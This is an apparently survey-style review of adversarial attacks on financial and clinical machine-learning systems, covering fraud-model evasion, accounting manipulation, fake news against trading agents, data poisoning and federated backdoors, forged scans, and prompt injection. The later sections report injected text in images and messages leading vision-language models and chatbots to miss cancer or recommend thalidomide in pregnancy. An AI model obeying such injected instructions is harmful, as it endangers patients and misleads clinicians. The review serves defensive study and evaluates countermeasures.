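Fraud and credit models mostly use tabular data, and an attacker can usually change only a few columns. Some attacks work within this limit. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (2021) found that adding a couple of transactions to a customer's history, which a real customer could do by buying something, was enough to fool a neural network that uses that history. The fintech survey by Zeng and colleagues reports a success rate above 80% in black-box tests that changed only one or two records.

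The same survey describes an attack whose result is harder to interpret. On a popular dataset of European card payments, it cut the share of frauds a simple model caught from 92% to 56%. To keep the data anonymous, the dataset's publishers had replaced most of the original columns with mathematical combinations of them, so nobody can tell whether a real payment could produce the altered numbers.

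Loan data make the problem easier to see. The monthly payment I on a loan of L over T months at a monthly interest rate R has to satisfy

I = L × R(1 + R)ᵀ ÷ ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1).

A loan of €10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has a monthly payment of €332. An attack borrowed from image recognition might change only the payment, lowering it to €320, but the lender can reject that record because the payment doesn't match the loan's terms. A borrower who asks for 60 months instead has a payment of €222, and the record is valid.

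*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) tested attacks meant to turn rejected applications into accepted ones, on models trained on data from Lending Club, a US lender. The data had 19 columns that an attacker couldn't change and ten relationships like the one above.

| Attack | Model | Fooled the model | Fooled it with a valid record |
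|---|---|---|---|
| Standard image-style attack | Neural network | 22% | 0% |
| Same attack, penalised for broken rules | Neural network | 22% | 10% |
| Search that includes the rules | Neural network | 99.9% | 97% |
| Search that includes the rules | Random forest | 62% | 42% |

The search shows that many valid applications could fool the model, but a lender that ran only the standard attack would conclude that it was safe. Adversarial training lowered the 97% only to 85%. However, the search needs the model's score for every trial application, and a real applicant sees only the decision.

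More recent work confirms that the result can depend on how the attack is tested. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran the same attack on Lending Club data in two ways. When they ignored the rules for valid records during the attack and discarded invalid records afterwards, an average of 3.7 successful records remained. When they applied the rules during the attack and allowed changes only to columns that a borrower controls, the average was 2,832.3, or roughly a tenth of the test set.

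On a dataset of online payments, applying the rules during the attack produced more valid records, but limiting the attacker to columns they could realistically change then removed most of the gain. So a valid record isn't necessarily one that a fraudster could create. Adversarial training was the best defence that Zeng and colleagues tested, while trimming extreme values from the inputs was unreliable.

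Older success rates should therefore be treated with caution. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) found that 33 of the 53 studies it reviewed had considered which columns an attacker could change. One of the reviewed studies reported that up to 99% of the generated records broke the rules.

A fraudster also has to learn what works before the bank blocks the card. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) designs an attack around this limit, using a program that tries payments and learns from which ones get through. The attack was more effective than earlier ones on card-fraud models, but every failed attempt gives the bank a declined payment to investigate.

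### Accounts that still balance

A company that wants to deceive investors can alter its accounts, although the totals still have to agree. Analysts look for manipulation with formulas such as the M-score, which combines eight ratios with fixed weights. They treat a score above −1.78 as a sign that the company has manipulated its earnings.

Suppose a company has sales of €100 million a year for two years, and customers owe it €10 million at the end of each. If it invents €10 million of sales in the second year, it also has to show another €10 million owed by customers. Unpaid bills then rise from 10% to 18% of sales. The changes in the ratios for unpaid bills and sales growth add about 0.84 to the M-score, which would move a company from −2.5 to −1.66 if the other ratios stayed the same. Inventing sales to raise earnings therefore tends to raise the fraud score too.

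*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding changes to company accounts that both raise earnings per share and lower the M-score, a measure of likely earnings manipulation. The method concentrates on whichever goal is further from being met. The researchers worked with accountants and a lawyer to define realistic manipulations, then applied them to 979 years of accounts from 402 companies with confirmed fraud. The method achieved both goals in 49% to 66% of cases, depending on how much each figure could change, compared with 13% for the best of the other methods.

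The white-box assumption is realistic here because the M-score's formula is public. But Raff and colleagues counted any fall in the score as a success, even if the score stayed above −1.78. The average fall was between 9% and 16%, so it is unclear how many companies would have escaped suspicion. The experiment also left out the bank statements and stock counts that auditors can compare with a company's accounts.

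Using a second fraud formula helped somewhat. Accounts designed to fool only the M-score met all three goals (higher earnings and lower scores on both formulas) in 27% to 37% of cases, compared with 43% to 63% when they were designed to fool both formulas. A second formula is a better defence if the company doesn't know which one the regulator uses.

### From a wrong prediction to a loss

A missed fraud costs the bank money almost immediately. The card's spending limit caps the loss from one payment, and the fraudster can repeat the attack only until the bank or the customer notices. Worldwide card fraud came to $33.41 billion in 2024, according to Zeng and colleagues in *FraudBench*, but that figure doesn't separate out fraud that deliberately evaded a model. Human review does little to limit the damage, because analysts mostly look at payments the model has flagged.

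A wrongly approved loan costs the lender money only if the borrower defaults. Staff may also check income and identity documents before paying out a large loan, and may catch false statements that the model missed.

In trading, a wrong prediction doesn't necessarily cause a loss. Wang and Saxena simulated an agent trading over two months with $10,000 of its own money and $10,000 in borrowed money. One false report could make it place a trade of about $16,000 in the direction the attacker chose. Yet a single forced trade left the agent $30 to $125 better off on average, because ordinary price movements affected its returns more than the attack did.

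Repeated attacks had larger but equally uneven effects, which depended on share prices the attacker did not control. A campaign that pushed the agent to buy left it $1,309 better off on average, mostly because one of the six shares did very well. A campaign that pushed it to sell cost it $309. The buying campaign also increased the agent's largest drop from peak value by 7.9 percentage points on average, so the customer took on much more risk without choosing to.

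Other experiments found clearer losses. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes one in which altering a single day's headlines with look-alike letters and hidden text lowered annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.7 at most. In *TradeTrap* (2025), coordinated fake news reduced an adaptive agent's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, from 4.34 to 3.20. A second agent, which followed a more rigid procedure, kept stable returns even though the fake news still influenced its decisions, so limiting what an agent may do can protect its owner from losses.

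Position limits work the same way. If the agent in Wang and Saxena's simulation could commit only 10% of its buying power on the strength of one unconfirmed report, a false headline would lead it to trade $2,000 instead of $16,000. They recommend a limit of this kind but didn't test it. The limit would also slow the agent's response to real news.

To profit, an attacker has to trade against the victim, which takes capital, speed and a brokerage account that investigators can trace. Wang and Saxena estimate that each attack costs an agent an extra $5 to $20 in trading and could earn the attacker around $10 per agent. Ten thousand agents would yield about $100,000 under those assumptions. Competing traders would reduce the gain if they recognised the false report and took the other side.

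### Could many firms err together?

Regulators worry more about many models making the same mistake than about one model losing money. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI-based trading could lead firms to take similar positions and amplify a shock. It was also concerned that weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. An attacker could try to trigger either problem, though both could also happen without one.

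Several experiments give this concern some support. Order patterns and price changes designed for one model also worked on others, and the same false headlines worked on language models from three companies. Wang and Saxena argue that agents reading the same news under similar policies would trade in the same direction within seconds. Ten thousand agents like theirs would place about $160 million of orders. That is a small part of a day's trading in Apple shares, but it could greatly change a small company's share price.

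Their results also suggest limits to this herding. The success rate ranged from 34% to 87% across shares, and a cautious trading policy lowered it from 70% to 28%. Agents with different plans reacted differently to the same text. Agents that already owned the share didn't change their decisions, but this was because they were already planning to sell. A real population of agents would hold different positions, so a single headline probably wouldn't change all their decisions.

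Nobody has measured how such a population would behave. Wang and Saxena replayed historical prices, so their agents' orders didn't affect the market, and no other traders could respond. US exchanges pause all trading if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and pause individual shares after sudden moves. These pauses give people time to check a report like the false headline that briefly wiped $136 billion off US shares in 2013. But they don't undo trades that agents have already made, and pausing one share doesn't correct the false report.

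Investigators might also struggle to establish what happened. Of the trading systems that *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reviewed, only NextFund logged the path from evidence to trade. Without such records, a regulator could see that thousands of agents had sold the same share but not whether they had all read the same false report.

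## What can corrupted training data do to financial models?

A fraudulent payment that gets past a bank's fraud model can also corrupt the data used to retrain it. Banks retrain these models on recent payments, and a fraud that nobody has reported enters the training data labelled "honest". A fraudster can therefore poison a model just by evading it, without breaking into the bank's systems.

None of the experiments below involved a working financial system. The main study of this retraining loop used real bank records with artificial frauds added. The other financial experiments, most of them from before 2025, used public or widely shared data on share prices, gas prices, loans and insurance claims.

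### How missed fraud becomes training data

The toy fraud model flags a night payment if its scaled amount, a, is above 1. Suppose a fraudster makes a series of night payments with a = 0.95, and all of them pass. If the bank then retrains the model with these payments labelled as honest, the limit might rise to 1.1. The fraudster can then make payments with a = 1.05, and the next retraining may raise the limit again.

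*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulates this process against several kinds of fraud model. The simulated attacker took over customers' online accounts and studied the customers' normal spending. The attacker then tested each transfer on a substitute model and sent it only if that model accepted it. Transfers that the bank's model also accepted became part of its training data.

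An attacker with full knowledge of the bank's system went unnoticed and stole up to €1 million from 30 customers. When the attacker had partial or no knowledge, the bank detected the attack 55% to 91% of the time. But the attacks lasted up to a couple of months, long enough for the attacker to steal an average of between €41,995 and €388,342. These totals include what the attacker would have stolen by evasion alone, so they don't show how much the retraining added.

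The damage can also build up slowly and then accelerate. In a 2024 test described in the fintech survey by Zeng and colleagues, Zhan and colleagues added a few malicious examples in each round of retraining. The model's error rate was 0.21% at the fifth round, 0.73% at the tenth and 30% at the fifteenth. The test used simple artificial data, so a real fraud model's error rate may not jump in the same way.

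As a defence, Paladini and colleagues altered honest payments to look like stealthy frauds, then added the ones the model missed to the training data with the correct label. This cut the average theft by 32% to 96% when the attacker had limited knowledge, and sometimes stopped the attack completely. The reduction was 18% to 84% when the attacker knew everything, including the defence. One type of model, which relies on analysts to label selected payments, benefited less and sometimes did worse. The defence also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the model, which could create a lot of extra work for the bank's analysts.

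The loop is probably weaker in lending, because a borrower who defaults produces a correct label whatever the model predicted. It could be stronger in money-laundering detection, where there is often no victim to complain, so a wrong label may never be corrected.

### What an extra 1% of missed fraud costs

The invented bank from earlier handles a million payments a month, including 1,000 frauds worth €500 each on average. If poisoning makes its model miss an extra 1% of the frauds, the loss is

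1,000 × €500 × 0.01 = €5,000 a month,

or €60,000 a year. A bank with 100 million payments a month and the same fraud rate would lose €6 million a year. Most of that would be gone for good, since banks expect to recover less than a quarter of their fraud losses, according to Paladini and colleagues.

If each month's retraining makes the model miss another 1%, the extra share rises from 1% in January to 12% in December, and the smaller bank loses €390,000 over the year instead of €60,000.

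The smaller bank would also struggle to notice the problem early. If its model normally catches 90% of frauds, the number it misses varies by about ten a month by chance, so ten extra misses in January would not stand out, though thirty in March probably would. At the larger bank, the number varies by only about 100, so 1,000 extra misses would be obvious in the first month, provided customers had reported them.

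### Flipped labels

An attacker who can edit the training data directly has more options. In *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models*, Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on daily Google share prices. It used 30 days of prices to decide whether to buy or sell, looking 14 days ahead. They found the 10% of training examples on which a clean model lost the most money, swapped "buy" and "sell" in their labels, and retrained. A model usually loses money on an example because it chose wrongly, so the new model learns the same wrong choice from the swapped label.

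In a trading simulation on later prices, the model trained on clean data made $2,748 and the one trained on poisoned data lost $915. Accuracy fell only slightly, because it gives every mistake equal weight regardless of how much money the mistake loses. The result covers a single share. Gallagher and colleagues also didn't compare the attack with flipping a random 10% of the labels, so it is unclear how much the choice of examples mattered.

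A trading firm could detect this attack quite easily by recalculating the labels from its price records. Fraud labels are harder to check.

The evidence on flipped fraud labels is weak. In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped 5% of the labels in a set of one million insurance claims. They report that the share of frauds the model caught fell from 88% to 47%. Zeng and colleagues cite this as confirmation that random flips can cause severe errors, but the published figures are inconsistent. After poisoning, the model reportedly caught 47% of frauds and flagged 2.8% of honest claims, and 38% of its alarms were correct. Those rates imply that about 3.5% of the claims were fraudulent and that overall accuracy was about 95%, whereas the paper reports an accuracy of 74.5%.

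The paper also describes the 5% as a share of all labels in one place and as a share of the fraud labels in another. The difference matters a lot when fraud is rare. If 3.5% of claims are fraudulent, relabelling 5% of the honest claims as fraud creates more false fraud labels than real ones, which could easily confuse a model. Relabelling 5% of the fraudulent claims as honest would probably affect the model much less.

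### Altered price histories

Attackers can also change the numbers a forecast depends on instead of the labels. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) studies a model that predicts the next price from recent ones, then uses that prediction to predict the price after that. Despite the paper's title, this is an evasion attack, because the model is already trained and doesn't change.

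In one small example, a model predicts each day's value by multiplying the previous day's value by 0.5 and subtracting 0.6 times the value from the day before that. With values of 1 on Monday and 2 on Tuesday, it predicts 0.4, −1 and −0.74 for Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. If an attacker raises Tuesday's value to 2.5, all three predictions change, to 0.65, −1.18 and −0.98.

Alfeld and colleagues also fitted such a model to US natural gas prices from 2014. The attacker could add a total of 0.1 to the past prices, in the same units as the prices. Zeng and colleagues misread this limit as 10%. The attacker was very effective at producing two upward spikes of 0.15 in a ten-day forecast. When the goal was two dips, the attacker did well on the second but less well on the first. The experiment measured changes in the forecasts, not trading losses.

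If the forecaster later retrained the model on the falsified prices, the attack would become poisoning, but Alfeld and colleagues didn't test that. *BACKTIME* (2024) describes a backdoor attack that alters the training data directly. The attacker inserts a short trigger at chosen moments in the historical data and replaces the values that follow with a chosen pattern. The trained model is meant to forecast normally until the trigger appears, and then to predict the pattern. *BadTime* (2025) extends such backdoors to longer forecasts, but its attacker also adjusts the model during training, so the attack suits a dishonest contractor who trains the model better than someone who only supplies data.

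Comparing data from different suppliers helps against falsified market prices, but it doesn't work for data that only one company collects, such as estimates of a shop's sales based on card payments.

### Joint credit and fraud models

In vertical federated learning, a bank and its partners hold different facts about the same customers. The bank might know which borrowers defaulted, while a lending platform knows what they buy online.

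*Universal Adversarial Backdoor Attacks to Fool Vertical Federated Learning in Cloud-Edge Collaboration* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) studies a platform that trains a model jointly with a bank and wants the model to approve bad borrowers. The platform never sees who defaulted, but it can partly infer this from the corrections it receives during training, which tend to be larger for defaulters because they are rarer. It uses these corrections to design one fixed change to its data, then plants a backdoor by applying that change to all its training records in a single round. Later, the platform makes the same change to an applicant's data, and the model rates the applicant as safe. The change doesn't have to look plausible, because the bank never sees the platform's data.

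The experiment used about 108,000 public Lending Club loans and 10,000 loans that Zhongyuan Bank in China released for a competition. Chen and colleagues divided the columns at random between two simulated partners. The table shows the share of defaulters that the model rated as safe. The trigger was present in every row except the first.

| Model | Lending Club | Zhongyuan |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model, no trigger | 32% | 66% |
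| Backdoor, no defence | 99% | 100% |
| Backdoor, plain noise added to the corrections | 73% | 100% |
| Backdoor, optimised noise | 45% | 76% |
| Backdoor, noise scaled to each correction | 13% | 43% |
| Backdoor, filter for corrupted data | 97% | 97% |

The backdoor barely affected the model's performance on ordinary applicants. It was also much more effective than two attacks that changed only the live data. The better of those two got 53% of defaulters approved on the Lending Club data and 11% on the Zhongyuan data.

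The Zhongyuan result is less dramatic than it looks, because the clean model would have passed two-thirds of the defaulters anyway. Scaled noise was the best defence, but it made the model reject many good borrowers whose data carried the trigger, and its results varied widely between runs. Chen and colleagues didn't estimate financial losses. A platform that sent the bank many bad borrowers would attract attention once they defaulted, but by then the bank would already have lent the money.

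Later work has mostly moved away from financial data. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2025 backdoor for the same kind of joint model. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, but the test used photographs and the attacker needed some labelled examples.

Banks with different customers can also train a joint model, for example to detect money laundering. Zeng and colleagues warn that one participant could plant a backdoor that lets certain transfers through and keeps working after that participant leaves. The evidence for this again comes from other fields. In *Beyond Traditional Threats*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed a backdoor that fades more slowly than most. On a set of traffic-sign images, its success rate 120 training rounds after the attack was more than 50 percentage points above that of earlier methods.

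### Which checks would catch the damage

Banks usually test a new model on held-out data (past cases not used in training). This should catch random label flipping if the test labels are correct. It works badly against the retraining loop, because unreported frauds are labelled "honest" in the test data too. It would also miss the backdoor in the joint credit model. For a trading model, the test could miss an attack like the one on the Google model unless it measures profit as well as accuracy.

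Comparing the new model with one trained on different data can reveal more. An older fraud model would still flag some of the payments that a poisoned one lets through. However, the two models' results will also differ because customers' habits change. A lender could compare the joint credit model with one trained only on its own data and look closely at applicants whom only the joint model approves.

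The most direct remedy for the retraining loop is for the bank to correct its labels before the next retraining, using customers' fraud reports, which often arrive weeks after the fraud. The bank could also keep recent payments out of the training data until customers have had time to report fraud, but the model would then be slower to learn about new kinds of fraud. Paladini and colleagues found that filtering out unusual training examples brought no significant improvement, because the fraudster imitates the customer's normal spending.

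When several banks train a model together, the server can use robust aggregation, which limits the influence of suspicious updates. *PVBRF-ID* (2026) compared several such methods on network-intrusion data. Rejecting unusually large updates didn't stop the backdoor at all, because backdoor updates are small. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, cut the attack success rate to 5%. Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates that most resemble one another, failed completely in five of ten runs.

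Zeng and colleagues describe an attack that gets past a trimmed mean by pushing the model slightly in the same direction every round, until its answers are no better than guesses. Testing the model on held-out data would expose this quickly, so the two checks work well together. Neither helps much against the lending platform's backdoor, because in vertical federated learning each partner trains its own part of the model and the server has no comparable updates to average.

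## How can altered images, records and text mislead clinical AI?

Hospitals and insurers use models that read scans, billing codes and clinical notes, and an attacker can alter any of these. In a perturbation attack, the attacker changes many pixels so slightly that a doctor sees no difference, but the model reaches a different diagnosis. An attacker can also put text into an image or a message, which a language model may treat as an instruction or as fact. Both are evasion attacks because they change only the model's input. A forged scan, in which somebody has added or removed a tumour, differs because it can deceive the radiologist as well as the model.

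### Why an invisible change can reverse a diagnosis

A scan gives a model a huge number of inputs, and tiny changes to all of them can add up. Suppose a model reads 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001, and reports a tumour if the total is above 0. An attacker who knows the weights moves every pixel by 0.02 in whichever direction lowers the total. Each change is worth only 0.00002, but together they lower the total by

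150,000 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 3.

A scan that scored 2 now scores −1, and the model classifies it as tumour-free. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and move the total by about 0.008, so ordinary scanner noise doesn't cause such errors. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they behave enough like one for the attack to work.

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, using three models they built to resemble the best medical classifiers of the time. The models detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in photographs of moles. The table shows their accuracy.

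| Input | Retina | Chest X-ray | Mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 91% | 95% | 88% |
| Perturbation, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Perturbation designed on a substitute model | 0.01% | 15% | 38% |
| Visible patch designed on a substitute model | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| Patch made from an ordinary image | 79% | 92% | 68% |

The substitute models had the same design as the targets, so an outsider who had to guess the design might have done worse. But most medical image models at the time were adapted from a few public networks, which made guessing easier. A person would see the patches, so they are a threat mainly where nobody looks at the image.

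### Who gains from fooling a clinical model

Finlayson and colleagues argued that the most likely attackers were insiders with a financial motive. Many American doctors earn a fee for each procedure, and an insurer might one day require a model to confirm a diagnosis before it pays. A dishonest dermatologist could perturb photographs of harmless moles to get paid for removing them. If the dermatologist chose borderline cases, on which experts disagree, a human reviewer would struggle to prove fraud. Insurers could also perturb images to avoid paying for surgery.

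A follow-up paper, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), covers records and text in more detail. The Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised doctors on its website not to enter the billing code for metabolic syndrome for patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse the claim. It recommended the codes for the separate conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Every code on such a claim is accurate, but the choice of codes changes the insurer's decision. Software could automatically search for such combinations of codes, and for wording that has a similar effect. In a hypothetical example, writing "lumbago" instead of "back pain" helps to lower a patient's predicted risk of opioid abuse.

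The 2019 article reported that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack of this kind in healthcare. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Finlayson (2019) acknowledged that the imaging scenario was hypothetical, having found no insurer or regulator that used image models for approvals. Finlayson also thought that attacks meant to hurt patients were unlikely, since people had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade and few seemed motivated to do it.

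### Perturbing the background of a scan

Later work tested attacks on vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in words. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) altered only the parts of a scan outside the area of medical interest, which drew the model's attention away from the disease and towards the background. They designed the attack on public image models and then tried it on six vision-language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one case, a model that had reported a possible brain tumour described the same MRI scan as normal after the attack.

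Another language model graded from 0 to 1 how far each attack had produced a wrong but plausible diagnosis. Ghosh and colleagues' attack scored 0.79 on InternVL, an open model, and between 0.46 and 0.48 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These grades are not misdiagnosis rates. They also combine the grades with a measure of how little the image changed. On that combined scale, they report 0.41 for their attack on GPT-5, nearly double the 0.23 they give for the best earlier attack. But their results table lists an earlier attack at 0.33, so the improvement is much smaller than they say.

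They also tested defences that add noise to the image or filter it before it reaches the model. They call their attack robust to these defences because it still beat a rival attack. However, the defences reduced the damage considerably, with their attack's grade on a specialised medical model falling from 0.68 to about 0.32.

### A shared model across five hospitals

Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026), in *Secure yet fragile*, an April study, compared evasion with backdoors in federated learning. Five simulated hospitals trained a classifier on top of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to written descriptions. The hospitals combined their work in one of four ways:

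- FedAvg averages all of their updates.
- FedProx does the same but discourages updates that stray far from the joint model.
- FedBN lets each hospital keep its own settings for rescaling the numbers inside the model.
- FedPer lets each hospital keep its own final layer, which turns the model's reading of an image into a category.

In the evasion attack, the attacker had full access to the model at one hospital and altered images in ten small steps. The table shows accuracy before and after the weakest version of the attack, whose changes were invisible by the study's own test.

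| Method | CT slices, clean | CT slices, attacked | Bowel tissue, clean | Bowel tissue, attacked | Kidney cells, clean | Kidney cells, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 90% | 77% | 85% | 38% | 59% | 4% |
| FedProx | 76% | 6% | 75% | 5% | 46% | 0% |
| FedBN | 73% | 3% | 73% | 1% | 42% | 0% |
| FedPer | 41% | 1% | 76% | 0% | 46% | 0% |

Stronger perturbations did more damage, but the strongest failed the invisibility test on all three datasets. Fime and colleagues write that perturbations spread from one hospital to the others through the joint model. The evasion tests don't show this, because they used altered images on already trained models.

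A backdoor spreads because it stays in the joint model, whereas evasion affects only the altered image. The results below are for the strongest of three settings.

| Method and dataset | Clean accuracy before poisoning | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, bowel tissue | 85% | 19% | 99.93% |
| FedAvg, kidney cells | 59% | 32% | 100% |
| FedProx, kidney cells | 46% | 44% | 99.98% |
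| FedBN, kidney cells | 42% | 41% | 99.65% |
| FedProx, bowel tissue | 75% | 76% | 54% |
| FedPer, bowel tissue | 76% | 83% | 11% |
| FedPer, CT slices | 41% | 33% | 0% |

The two FedAvg results are probably the least dangerous, although they look the most alarming, because a hospital would quickly notice that its model had stopped working. They may not be real backdoors. On kidney cells, FedAvg and FedPer both scored exactly 32.07% at every strength of attack, which suggests the models were giving almost every image the same label. If that label is the one the attacker wants, the success rate is 100% whether or not the trigger does anything. FedProx and FedBN are more worrying on kidney cells, because their ordinary accuracy hardly changed while the trigger worked almost every time.

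The 0% for FedPer also needs careful interpretation. Training changed only the model's final layer, which hospitals don't share under FedPer. A compromised hospital therefore has little to pass on, but the honest hospitals also learn little from one another, which may be why the model was only 41% accurate on CT slices to begin with.

Fime and colleagues tested two defences that work on a finished model, which avoids the extra computation of adversarial training. They conclude that both help, but their results are mixed. Under the weak attack on CT slices, the first defence, which adds a counter-perturbation to the image, cut FedAvg's accuracy from 77% to 21%. The second, CLIPure, which corrects the model's internal description of the image, left FedAvg at 74% and raised FedPer from 1% to 28%.

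Retraining all of CLIP instead of just its final layer helped much more, raising FedBN's score under the same attack on CT slices from 3% to 96%, though training took about four times as long. FedAvg scored only 5%, apparently because its training had failed. Ordinary retraining seldom gives this much protection, so researchers should repeat the test with other attacks before a hospital relies on this defence.

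The study provides little evidence about harm to patients. In the CT task, for example, the model had to name the organ in the image, which doctors can do without a model.

### Instructions hidden in images

Prompt injection works on clinical models as well as on trading agents, and the instructions can be inside an image. Unlike a perturbation, these instructions are words a person could read, so the attacker can write them without calculations or a substitute model and only has to get them into the model's input.

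Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested four models from 2024 on images from 18 cancer patients, including scans, skin photographs and tissue slides. They added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy, placing it in the typed prompt, in the image itself or in the preceding image. The table shows how often each model missed the cancer.

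| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Tiny or faint text, which a person could easily overlook, worked about as well as large text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint text was less effective on the two Claude models. Clusmann and colleagues tested two defenses, telling the models to behave ethically and having a second copy of each model check the first one's answer. Neither defense helped three of the models, but the ethical instruction cut successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28%. None of these models was fit to diagnose cancer unaided, since even without an attack the best one missed one case in six.

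Newer models did better but still failed often. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) put false text into 100 short videos of operations and endoscopies. When the text stayed on screen throughout, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 65% to 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini-high. When it appeared only briefly, Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 71% to 73%.

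Zhang and colleagues also tested labels that falsely denied or falsely claimed bleeding. When the label denied it, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised real bleeding in 77% of tests, down from 100%. When the label claimed it, the model's accuracy on clips without bleeding fell from 90% to 67%. Disguising the false text as an equipment readout made it less effective on Gemini 2.5 Pro but not on o4-mini-high. Asking the models to reason step by step helped one and hurt another, although with only ten bleeding clips these differences could be due to chance.

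Image filters are unlikely to solve this problem. Adding noise can disrupt a delicate pixel pattern, but it usually leaves text in the image legible. Rejecting every image that contains text would exclude the many scans that legitimately carry names, dates and measurements.

### Altered messages to medical chatbots

Patients and doctors also type questions to language models, and an attacker can alter those messages on the way. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated this with 12 medical scenarios and three small commercial models. Some attacks added instructions that fitted the patient's situation, while others added invented research or guidelines. The models gave the unsafe advice the attacker wanted in 102 of 108 conversations, compared with 4 of 108 without an attack. Five doctors had ranked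 the scenarios by potential harm, and the attack succeeded in 42 of 45 conversations in the most dangerous group. (The paper swaps this figure with the one for the group below.)

Lee and colleagues then tried the most dangerous scenario on larger models, attempting to make them recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, manipulated models recommended ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease.

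The larger models faced an attacker whose code ran in the user's browser. That attacker could rewrite the chatbot's answer directly on the screen, so the model's weakness adds little to the danger. The weakness matters more where the attacker can alter only the input, for example by planting false guidelines on a website the chatbot consults.

### Forged scans

Forging a scan changes what it shows, whereas perturbing it leaves a tumour visible to a doctor. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) trained generative networks to add signs of cancer to mammograms or remove them. The forgeries reversed a diagnostic model's answer in 42 of the 44 cases with cancer and 209 of the 319 without that it had originally got right.

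Those numbers aren't necessarily evidence of a weakness in the model. If the forger has removed a tumour from the image, "no cancer" is the correct reading of the altered image, so a more robust model would also miss the patient's cancer.

Five breast-imaging specialists looked for the forgeries and spotted between 29% and 71% of them. Training had mixed results, and two of the five became significantly worse at recognising real images after studying pairs of real and forged ones.

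A study of X-rays made with ChatGPT suggests that forgeries have become easier to make but are still hard to detect. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that only seven of 17 radiologists noticed the fakes before anyone told them to look. Once they knew, they told real from fake 70% to 75% of the time. According to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, GPT-4o was 85% accurate and GPT-5 83%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro only 56%.

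### What a clinician or a fingerprint would catch

Zhou and colleagues expect doctors to catch perturbations fairly easily, because the model's answer won't match what they see. This is plausible for an obvious tumour but less so for borderline cases, and it depends on someone reading the scan without relying on the model. Some systems also work without a doctor. In 2018, the FDA allowed the sale of a model that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician's input, and a patient who asks a chatbot for advice may never show the answer to anyone.

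A surgeon can check a bleeding alert by looking, but may have no reason to search for a sponge missed by a model that helps count them. Clusmann and colleagues recommend that people check critical decisions, but neither they nor Zhou and colleagues measured how many of a manipulated model's errors a doctor would correct.

Checking where an image came from may be more reliable than judging how it looks. Finlayson and colleagues proposed that a scanner compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, as it takes each image. Changing even one pixel changes the fingerprint, so the hospital can detect a perturbation, an added sentence or a forged tumour without recognising the attack. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes a similar proposal from the ChatGPT study to attach the technologist's cryptographic signature to each image at capture.

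A fingerprint protects only against changes made after it is created, so it doesn't catch a patch stuck to the camera lens, or a dermatologist who photographs a mole from whichever angle gives the diagnosis that pays the most. Hospitals also receive many scans from outside clinics, sometimes on discs, so those clinics would need the same system.

Adversarial training doesn't depend on where the image came from, but it usually makes a model somewhat less accurate on ordinary patients. If accuracy fell by two percentage points, a clinic that screens 10,000 people a year would get 200 more wrong answers a year, whether or not anyone attacked the model. Finlayson and colleagues regard this as both an ethical and a technical question.

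### Missed disease and false alarms

A false positive usually leads to another test, which gives someone a chance to notice the mistake, but after a false negative there is often no further testing. This matters most where the model decides which scans a radiologist reads, because the radiologist may not see a scan in which the model missed a cancer.

False alarms still do harm by causing anxiety and unnecessary biopsies, and staff may start to ignore a system that raises too many. In the bleeding tests, false labels cut the accuracy of one model, Qwen 2.5-VL, from 70% to 3% on clips without bleeding, and a surgical team would probably switch off a model that raised so many false alarms.

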